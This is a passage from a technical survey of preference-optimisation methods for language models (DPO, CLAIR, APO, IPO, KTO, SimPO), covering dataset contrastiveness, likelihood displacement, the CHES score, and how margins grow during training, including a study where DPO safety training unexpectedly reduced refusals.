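One remedy for the first gap is to make pairs more contrastive, so that the two responses differ only in what makes one better. To test this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their own method is called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). GPT-4 Turbo did the revising and judging, except that the judgements of off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback.

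| Dataset | Rejected response | Preferred response | Jaccard similarity (%) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's response | GPT-4 Turbo's minimal revision of it | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The worse of two Llama responses | The better of the two | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The worse of two responses from other models | The better of the two | 18.05 | 1,203 |
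| Stronger Preferred | Llama's response | GPT-4 Turbo's own response | 24.35 | 1,607 |

The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens in both responses divided by the number in either. The edit distance counts the single-character changes that turn one response into the other. After discarding faulty outputs, the researchers had about 32,000 on-policy pairs and 29,000 in each of the other datasets.

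For CLAIR, the prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo the role of a teacher who improves a student's answer with as few changes as possible and copies whatever needs no correction. In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's response gives the number of Paris restaurants as two in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the wrong count and keeps the outline, but it also adds a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and drops a closing question to the user. Even a minimal revision therefore contains several differences, partly because the prompt's instructions were to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging.

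CLAIR and Stronger Preferred make the most informative comparison. In both, Llama wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo supplied the preferred one. The main difference is whether GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's response, as in CLAIR, or wrote a new one. CLAIR produced the best result of the four on the researchers' main benchmark, while Stronger Preferred often made the model worse. The comparison isn't perfect, because a revision keeps much of Llama's text and so may differ in quality from a new response.

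The similarity figures are also only a rough measure of contrastiveness. CLAIR's lead over on-policy judging is small, since two samples from one model resemble each other anyway. And a pair that differed only in an exclamation mark would be close to 100% similar but teach the model nothing useful. To account for this, *DCRM* (2025) proposes dividing the difference in reward between two responses by the distance between them. This distance combines the number of token edits with the difference in the probabilities a model gives the two responses. A pair scores high if a small change in the text produces a large change in reward. But the score depends on a reward model, so any error in that model carries over.

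### The policy that a dataset implies

Pan and colleagues worked out which policy minimises the DPO loss for a given dataset, without assuming that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\pi^+(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ appears as the preferred response to prompt $x$, and $\pi^-(y \mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. They assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. The optimum is then

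$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Because the draws are independent, for any two responses $a$ and $b$, $a$ is preferred to $b$ with probability $\pi^+(a)\,\pi^-(b)$, and $b$ to $a$ with probability $\pi^+(b)\,\pi^-(a)$. The loss is lowest when the margin between $a$ and $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Writing the margin in log-probabilities and dividing by $\beta$ gives the formula.

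Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. They appear as preferred with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and as rejected with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the ratios of preferred to rejected are 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives the responses probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), multiplying each ratio by its reference probability gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3. Dividing these by their sum, 0.925, gives the first row of the table. The other rows change only the reference model and $\beta$.

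| Reference model | β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 0.27 | **0.41** | 0.32 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 | **0.59** | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.12 | **0.45** | 0.43 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.27 | **0.39** |

With $\beta = 1$, the first reference model leads to a policy that favours response 2, and the second to one that favours response 1, although the data and the loss are the same. The second policy favours response 1, even though that response is rejected twice as often as it is preferred, because the reference model strongly favours it. Halving $\beta$ squares the ratios, which gives the data more influence, and the second policy then favours response 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, both policies favour response 3, with probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.86, because it has the highest ratio, even though response 2 was preferred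 most often.

The formula contains no term for quality. Anything more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones becomes more common in the optimal policy, whether or not it made them better. Suppose the reference model writes the rejected responses and a stronger model writes the preferred ones. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy imitates the stronger model. At $\beta = 0.1$, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, it exaggerates every difference between the two models. If the stronger model answers a prompt with a list 20% of the time and the reference model does so 10% of the time, and they are otherwise alike, the optimal policy writes a list 99.7% of the time. Training in practice stops well short of that, but the 81 bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment suggest that the tendency exists.

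The independence assumption limits where the result applies. It fits Stronger Preferred, the least contrastive kind of data, where two models answer the same prompt separately. It doesn't fit judged pairs, where a response is rejected because the other one was better, and it fits CLAIR least of all, since each preferred response is a revision of the rejected one.

### Preferred quality and rejected quality

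Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that the preferred responses matter more than the rejected ones. If two sets of rejected responses differ only where preferred responses are rare, the resulting policies will be similar. They tested this on the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Geng and colleagues used. They took five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, which a large reward model graded as best, high, medium, low and worst. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers against those of a strong model, with a correction for length.

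The model scored 12.7% before DPO. When the rejected response was always the worst one, the score after DPO was 25.8% with a low-quality preferred response, 26.7% with a medium one, 30.9% with a high one and 36.5% with the best. The score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when the preferred response was always the best one and the rejected response varied from high quality to worst. All figures are averages of three runs. On GSM8K, scores varied by only 1.8 points whichever response was changed. The advantage of better preferred responses is therefore clearest on a benchmark where a language model judges style and substance together.

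Another experiment separated the effect of the preferred response's quality from that of the gap between the two responses. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas widening the gap with the same preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

Pan and colleagues also considered a version of DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current model writes new rejected ones throughout training. For small $\beta$, they prove this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because lowering the probability of responses in proportion to how often the model writes them has no net effect to first order. In their test, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8%.

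Geng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because the rejected responses did not come from the model in training. They found that SFT on weak responses can do harm while DPO on pairs of them helps. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 63.9 to 56.1 on eight benchmarks after SFT on responses from weaker models, and rose to 64.5 after DPO that preferred those responses to worse ones. They also found that the quality of the preferred responses matters up to roughly the model's own level and little beyond it, whereas Pan and colleagues found that performance kept improving as quality rose. The studies used different benchmarks and different measures of quality, so each could be right about its own case.

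Newer evidence suggests a larger role for the rejected responses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. The preferred solutions were the same in every run. The rejected solutions all failed at least one test, and came either from the model being trained or from a smaller one. Those from a smaller model gave better results in all 18 combinations. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failed solutions with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

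Cai and colleagues think that a model's own failures often share too much with correct solutions to provide a useful contrast. To test this, they compared failures from the same source that passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Those to which the reference model assigned lower probability worked better. Even failed solutions to the wrong problem were more useful than meaningless text of the same length. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a pair should differ as little as possible, since a solution to another problem has little in common with the preferred one. Minimal contrast may matter less when a program has checked both responses, because the preferred one is then certain to be better in the way that matters.

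### How large the gap should be

Researchers disagree about how much better the preferred response should be than the rejected one. Pan and colleagues cite two groups that got better results from large gaps (Khaki and colleagues; Gou and Nguyen) and two that favoured moderate ones (Pattnaik and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues). Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen models of different sizes, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. If that holds more widely, studies could reach opposite conclusions simply because some compared gaps below that level and others above it.

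*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested five minimum rating gaps and found win rates between 36.6% and 39.0%, with the highest at a gap of three. The gap itself may not explain the difference, because a high minimum also discards most of the pairs and leaves a larger share of preferred responses from the stronger teacher model. The 2.4-point difference could also be chance, since each setting was run only once. The paper also notes that DPO never uses the size of the rating gap. At the first update, the margin between the model's implicit rewards is zero for every pair, so a narrow win carries the same weight as a clear one. Later, the weight depends on those implicit rewards, which may not match the ratings.

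*Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit rewards and the scores of a separate reward model. Pairs chosen for having the widest gap under one reward model could be ambiguous under another that scored about as well on a standard benchmark. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures, calculating how far the model's current implicit reward margin falls short of the gap that the reward model assigns. Selecting pairs by this shortfall worked better than selecting them by either measure alone. *ξ-DPO* (2026) finds that datasets with small reward gaps need different settings from those with large gaps, so no single threshold suits both.

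Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, studied prompts rather than pairs. A model asked "Are you an AI assistant?" gives much the same answer every time, whereas its answers to "How to hack a computer?" may range from refusal to full instructions. They sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to estimate how strongly one would be preferred to another. They prove that a prompt where these preferences hardly vary can produce only a small DPO update. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the most variation gave better results than training on all of them. This favours large gaps, but among responses that the model itself might write, so a prompt's usefulness could depend on the model being trained.

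### Comparing whole datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with DPO on each of five datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, the largest comparison of public preference data. They kept the training settings constant and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. The Tülu 3 preference data gave every model its highest average. It raised one Llama model's average from 50.1 to 54.0, while the weakest dataset for that model, a collection of programming pairs, raised it only to 50.2.

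In four of the five datasets, the preferences of a separate reward model matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. The other labels are not necessarily wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes and even human labellers often disagree with one another. Agreement was higher for the programming pairs, probably because faulty code is easier to recognise.

Djuhera and colleagues built a sixth dataset, UltraMix, from the five. They kept pairs with well-written prompts where the reward model agreed with the label, and removed those whose preferred response scored too low. Training Llama on the resulting 170,000 pairs gave a score of 54.2, barely above the 54.0 from the Tülu data. Because scores on programming, mathematics and instruction-following had suffered, the researchers added 17,000 pairs for mathematics and code and 3,000 for general questions and reasoning. The final version is 30%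 smaller than the Tülu data, but it raised Llama's score to 56.0 and gave the best average for all eight models. Filtering by quality was therefore not enough, and the mix of tasks also mattered. Some of the gain may be specific to these benchmarks, since the researchers used results on them to decide what to add.

These results show that better data can improve a model substantially when everything else stays the same. Djuhera and colleagues kept the loss and the training settings fixed, so they could not measure the influence of either or establish that data quality alone determines the outcome. In Pan and colleagues' own formula, the result depends on the reference model and $\beta$ as well as the data.

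The quality of a preference dataset also depends on the model trained on it. ORPO, a general-purpose mixture, was the second-best of the five datasets for the Llama model and raised its average score by 2.0 points. It lowered the average of SmolLM-3, a 3-billion-parameter model, by 0.9 points, while UltraFeedback raised it by 2.9. ORPO therefore ranked above UltraFeedback on Llama but below it on SmolLM-3.

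## What the preference loss leaves open

Even a flawless dataset affects a model only through the loss. Djuhera and colleagues used DPO for every dataset they compared, and the DPO loss depends on one number per pair, the margin. Many different changes to a model produce the same margin, so even clear pairs don't fully determine the trained model.

### Three models with the same loss

Suppose the starting model assigns a probability of 3% to the exact wording of answer A, 6% to the exact wording of answer B, and the other 91% to all other replies to the pupil combined. The table shows three models that DPO might return. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward is the change in log-probability, so the margin is the change for A minus the change for B.

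| Model | Change for A | Change for B | Margin | DPO loss | A | B | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One up, one down | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.127 | 8.2% | 2.2% | 89.6% |
| Both up | +3 | +1 | 2 | 0.127 | 60.3% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Both down | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.127 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 98.6% |

All three models make A 3.7 times as probable as B. But the "both up" model usually gives the pupil answer A, while the "both down" model almost never writes either answer. It could instead write a good paraphrase of A or a longer version of the myth, and the loss has no term that distinguishes the two.

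D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that DPO does not always make the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less, though it is usually described that way. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same point by counting unknowns and equations. Training has to determine two probabilities for each pair, but the loss supplies only one equation, so the solutions form a line. Along that line, both probabilities can fall practically to zero.

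The gradient shows why training doesn't correct this later. Writing $m$ for the margin, each step of DPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The loss always pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with the same weight, $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) observes that the weight vanishes once the margin is large, however low both probabilities have fallen, so nothing raises the preferred response's probability again.

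A developer who watches the usual training curves may not notice when both responses in a pair lose probability. One common measure is the share of pairs with a positive margin. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that this measures only how often the preferred response has gained on the other, which can happen even when both have lost probability.

### Likelihood displacement

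Razin and colleagues call the "both down" case likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier papers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used a single prompt with single-token responses in each DPO run. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens.

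The probability of the preferred token fell in every run. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The drop was benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained. Base models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning behaved similarly.

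A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each possible next token has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

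The table shows this calculation with invented vectors, whose first coordinate roughly measures how affirmative a token is. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(-2, 1) - (-3, 0) = (1, 1)$, and one step adds this difference to the hidden embedding.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 46% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.7% |
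| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 5% | 54% |

"Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so the step away from "Never" is also a step towards "Yes". The margin is again 2. The example ignores changes to the unembeddings, which the full theory includes. The full theory is also strongly simplified, because it treats every hidden embedding as a separate parameter, whereas a real network computes them all from shared weights.

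### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected one. Adding these up over each response gives two vectors, $S^+ = \sum_k h^+_k$ and $S^- = \sum_k h^-_k$, and the score is

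$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

The inner product $\langle S^+, S^- \rangle$ estimates how much the preferred response's probability falls when training lowers the rejected one's. It is large if the model represents the two responses similarly. The squared length $\lVert S^+ \rVert^2$ estimates how much training on the preferred response's own tokens raises its probability. If $S^+ = (2, 0)$, a rejected response with $S^- = (3, 1)$ gives a score of $6 - 4 = 2$, which predicts displacement, and one with $S^- = (1, 3)$ gives $2 - 4 = -2$, which does not. In the exact theorem, each pair of positions has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive and set them all to one.

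The score depends on the model, so the same pair can be harmless for one model and risky for another. It also depends on length. Over 99% of the inner products for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-corrected version to filter data.

They tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback and training on five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a subset's scores, the more displacement it caused, in every model tested. Training on high-scoring pairs sharply lowered the probability of preferred responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone.

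### Training a model to refuse

Displacement often does no visible harm, since DPO has improved many models on ordinary benchmarks. Razin and colleagues looked for harm in safety training, where it is easy to tell whether a model has responded as intended. They had each model write two responses to each unsafe prompt they took from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

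DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the data contained nothing that rewarded helpfulness.

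The models already refused most of these prompts, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training then pushed the probability of one refusal down and another up, much like "Never" and "No", and compliance became more likely. Pairs of two harmful responses also made compliance more likely when Razin and colleagues trained on them alone.

They compared two remedies. One adds a supervised term to the loss, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, which directly rewards making the preferred response more probable. The other keeps the DPO loss and drops the pairs with high length-corrected CHES scores. The supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate further. However, the filter kept only 5% of the pairs. Keeping 15% still worked, but when the filter kept more than that, refusals fell again.

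Most of the pairs with low scores had one refusal and one harmful response. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by keeping only such pairs, without computing embeddings. CHES is more useful when the responses are harder to sort into two kinds, but in those cases it is also harder to tell whether displacement does harm.

Supervised terms are common in practice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that Meta added one when training its Llama models, and describes DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty to keep the probability of preferred responses high. These methods assume that the preferred responses deserve a higher probability, which may be false if the model already writes better responses.

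Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, apply the supervised loss only where DPO seems likely to go wrong. They split UltraFeedback by the gap between the two responses' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. Narrower gaps produced worse models. They also ran DPO on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, followed by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the other 7,387 pairs. This beat DPO alone on three benchmarks. They suspect that displacement causes the harm, but a narrow gap in ratings is not the same as a high CHES score, and pairs with narrow gaps may also be mislabeled more often.

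### Where the lost probability goes

Newer work describes a second cause of displacement, the squeezing effect, which arises because a softmax makes each token's probability depend on the scores of all the others. When training lowers the probability of a token in the rejected response, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable token therefore gains the most, and many of the others lose probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that this is most harmful when the rejected response is already very improbable. Lowering its probability further teaches the model little, but still moves probability from everything else, including the preferred response, to whatever the model was already most likely to write.

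This could explain why displacement often starts late. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked the probabilities of both responses through a DPO run and found that the preferred response's probability rose slowly before it declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. The paper also proves that the preferred response can lose probability when the two responses are similar, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' theory. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found in a simple experiment that one step that raised the probability of a preferred response also made its paraphrases more probable. By the same mechanism, lowering the probability of a rejected response may also lower that of a similar preferred response.

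Some remedies leave the data and the loss unchanged. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) modifies the optimisation algorithm to favour solutions where small changes in the model's scores hardly affect the loss.

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but this need not keep the whole model close to the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to the responses in the dataset. Suppose that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, which is likely when the dataset has two responses per prompt. Then every optimal policy for this second objective cuts the probability of each response in the dataset to at most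 $1/e$, or 37%, of its original value. The bound is $1/e$ because the function $t \log t$ behind the KL divergence has its minimum at $t = 1/e$, where $t$ is a response's new probability divided by its old one.

Pipano and colleagues therefore replace this function with one whose minimum is at $t = 1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, has an implicit reward of $\beta (\log t)/t$ instead of $\beta \log t$. If a rejected response falls to 14% of its original probability, DPO gives it an implicit reward of about $-2\beta$ and SquaredPO about $-15\beta$. A modest fall thus produces a wide margin, and the loss flattens out before the probabilities have dropped far. In a test on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

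### Anchored preference optimization

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues don't regard a fall in the preferred response as a fault in itself. If the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones, it should probably make both responses less probable. They propose to state the intended direction in the loss, which they call anchored preference optimization (APO). Writing $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the two main versions are

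$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

The APO-zero loss is lowest when the preferred response has become much more probable than under the reference model and the rejected one much less. Its anchor is an implicit reward of zero, meaning an unchanged probability (*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, 2026). The APO-down loss is lowest when the preferred response has become less probable and the rejected one has fallen much further.

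The gradients show how strongly each loss pushes. Let $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$ be the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 at zero, 0.10 at 2 or −2, and 0.007 at 5 or −5. Differentiating the losses gives these update directions:

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = \beta\,\delta(r^+)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \beta\,\delta(r^-)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = -\beta\,\delta(r^+)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \beta\,\delta(r^+ - r^-)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

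APO-zero always pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. Each push is strongest while that response's probability is near its original value and fades as the probability moves away in either direction. APO-down has two terms. The first pushes the preferred response's probability down, most strongly while its implicit reward is near zero. The second widens the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards, most strongly while that margin is near zero. At the first step, the two terms' effects on the preferred response cancel, so the loss pushes down only the rejected response. As the margin widens, the second term weakens and the net push on the preferred response turns downwards.

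These formulas also show a limit of anchoring. At the first step, when both implicit rewards are zero, APO-zero moves the parameters in the same direction as DPO, at half the strength. If the geometry of the embeddings makes that DPO step lower the probability of "No", the APO-zero step will lower it too. Later, once the probability of the rejected response has fallen a long way, APO-zero nearly stops pushing it down and can go on raising the preferred one, while DPO still pushes both equally hard. Neither APO loss has a term for responses outside the pair, so neither determines where the remaining probability goes.

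In practice, the losses mostly behaved as their names suggest. On 100 held-out pairs from each of their four datasets, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found the highest implicit rewards after training with APO-zero and the lowest after training with APO-down. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps, as expected from the gradients, and then moved towards APO-down.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred responses in the data are better than the model's own, and APO-down when they are worse. A developer therefore has to compare the data with the model, and the right loss for a dataset can change when the starting model does. Real datasets also contain pairs of both kinds. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a reward model could pick the loss for each pair, but they did not test this.

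*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) provides some independent evidence. It describes teaching language models new words using preference pairs. With DPO, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected outputs fell, and the models began to write degenerate text. Training became much more stable after the researchers switched to APO-up, a version of DPO with an extra reward for raising the preferred output above its original probability.

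### What IPO, KTO and SimPO constrain

Three other well-known losses differ from DPO in what they hold fixed. Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the margin a target. If $d$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(d - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that the developer chooses. A margin that overshoots the target costs as much as one that falls short. This limits how far training can separate the two responses, but it doesn't fix the probability of either. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO and found displacement there too.

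Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) was designed for single responses that carry a label of good or bad, so it has to treat each response separately. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write a version for pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma\big(r^+ - \beta\,\text{KL}\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,\text{KL} - r^-\big)$$

Here KL is the divergence between the current model and the reference model. The loss pushes the preferred response's implicit reward above $\beta\,\text{KL}$ and the rejected response's below it. If KL were zero, the loss would equal APO-zero minus a constant. Because KL is never negative, the preferred response must become more probable for its reward to exceed $\beta\,\text{KL}$, while the rejected response can become more or less probable. KTO therefore has the same risk as APO-zero when the model is already better than the preferred responses.

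Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a target for the gap. Dividing by length changes which response counts as more probable. A response of 10 tokens with a log-probability of −20 averages −2 per token, and one of 40 tokens with a log-probability of −40 averages −1, so SimPO scores the longer one higher although the model is far less likely to write it. SimPO constrains the gap between these averages. It sets no level for either response and, as Cho and colleagues point out, has nothing to stop the model from drifting away from its starting point.

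The table applies several losses to the three models from the beginning of the section, again with $\beta = 1$. For IPO, $\tau = 0.25$ puts the target at 2. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* also describes noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which scores each response separately. For consistently labelled pairs, the NCA loss is lowest when the preferred response has an implicit reward of about 0.69, so it sets a level for the reward as well as a direction. Lower is better within each row, and bold marks the lowest value unless there is a tie.

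| Loss | One up, one down | Both up | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| IPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APO-zero | **−0.46** | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| APO-down | −0.15 | 0.07 | **−0.61** |
| NCA | **1.13** | 2.23 | 1.49 |

SimPO is missing from the table because its value depends on response lengths. Of the losses listed, only those that use the preferred response's own probability as a separate quantity can distinguish the three models.

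### How wide the margin grows

DPO doesn't even fix the size of the margin, because with consistent labels its loss keeps falling as the margin widens, although ever more slowly. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives how the margin should change over time for a model with only two possible responses. It grows without limit under DPO, roughly as the logarithm of the training time, but levels off at $1/(2\tau)$ under IPO.

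In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. With $\tau = 0.1$, the predicted bound for IPO was 5. The table shows the margins for four seeds after 1,000 steps, not multiplied by $\beta$.

| Loss | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 785 | 2,219 | 152 | 348 |
| IPO | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

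The DPO runs used the same data, loss and starting model, but their margins differed by a factor of more than 14. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the training data. The difference would hardly be visible in the loss, because with $\beta = 0.1$ even the smallest of the four margins amounts to 15.2 in units of implicit reward, and a pair with that margin has a loss of less than a millionth. Once the loss is this close to zero, it no longer determines how much further the margin grows.

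DPO must produce most of a margin of 2,219 by making the incorrect solution less probable, because the log-probability of the correct solution can't rise above zero. Squeezing does the most damage when this happens, though Xu and colleagues did not report the two probabilities separately for these runs.

The same contrast appeared in seven models from five families, where DPO's margins ranged from 204 to 1,540 and IPO's from 0.5 to 7.2. The theory is better at predicting whether a margin has a limit than at predicting its value. When Xu and colleagues varied $\tau$ so that the predicted bound ran from 50 down to 2.5, the measured margins differed from the predictions by 33% on average. For DPO, they had to fit a constant to the data before the formula gave realistic numbers.

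Wrong labels limit DPO's margin as well. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed, the theory predicts that the margin settles at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, because the reversed pairs pull it back. In the experiments, reversing 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels reduced DPO's final margin from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64. The extreme margins therefore occur with clean data, such as solutions checked by a program, and margins may be much smaller for human preferences.

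Bounding the margin does not by itself make a model better. IPO scored about a point below DPO on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, for all three models Xu and colleagues tested. A wide margin isn't a sign of quality either, since the margin's correlation with accuracy on hard competition problems was only about 0.13. SimPO scored slightly higher than DPO on IFEval, although in another experiment it moved 82 times as far from the reference model.

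### Pairs that look alike

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend pairs that differ as little as possible, such as their CLAIR revisions. This seems to conflict with the advice of Razin and colleagues, who recommend clearly distinct pairs because similar ones cause displacement.

Distinguishing textual similarity from similarity in the model's embeddings resolves part of the conflict. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this request is against my rules" have almost no words in common, but a model may represent them similarly because both are refusals. "The wall is visible from the Moon" and "The wall is not visible from the Moon" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Jaccard similarity and edit distance compare the words, while CHES compares the embeddings. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement.

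Minimal revision also has an advantage under DPO. Until the two responses first differ, they contain the same tokens in the same context, so the gradient terms that raise and lower the probability of those tokens cancel exactly. Training therefore acts only on the tokens from the first difference onward.

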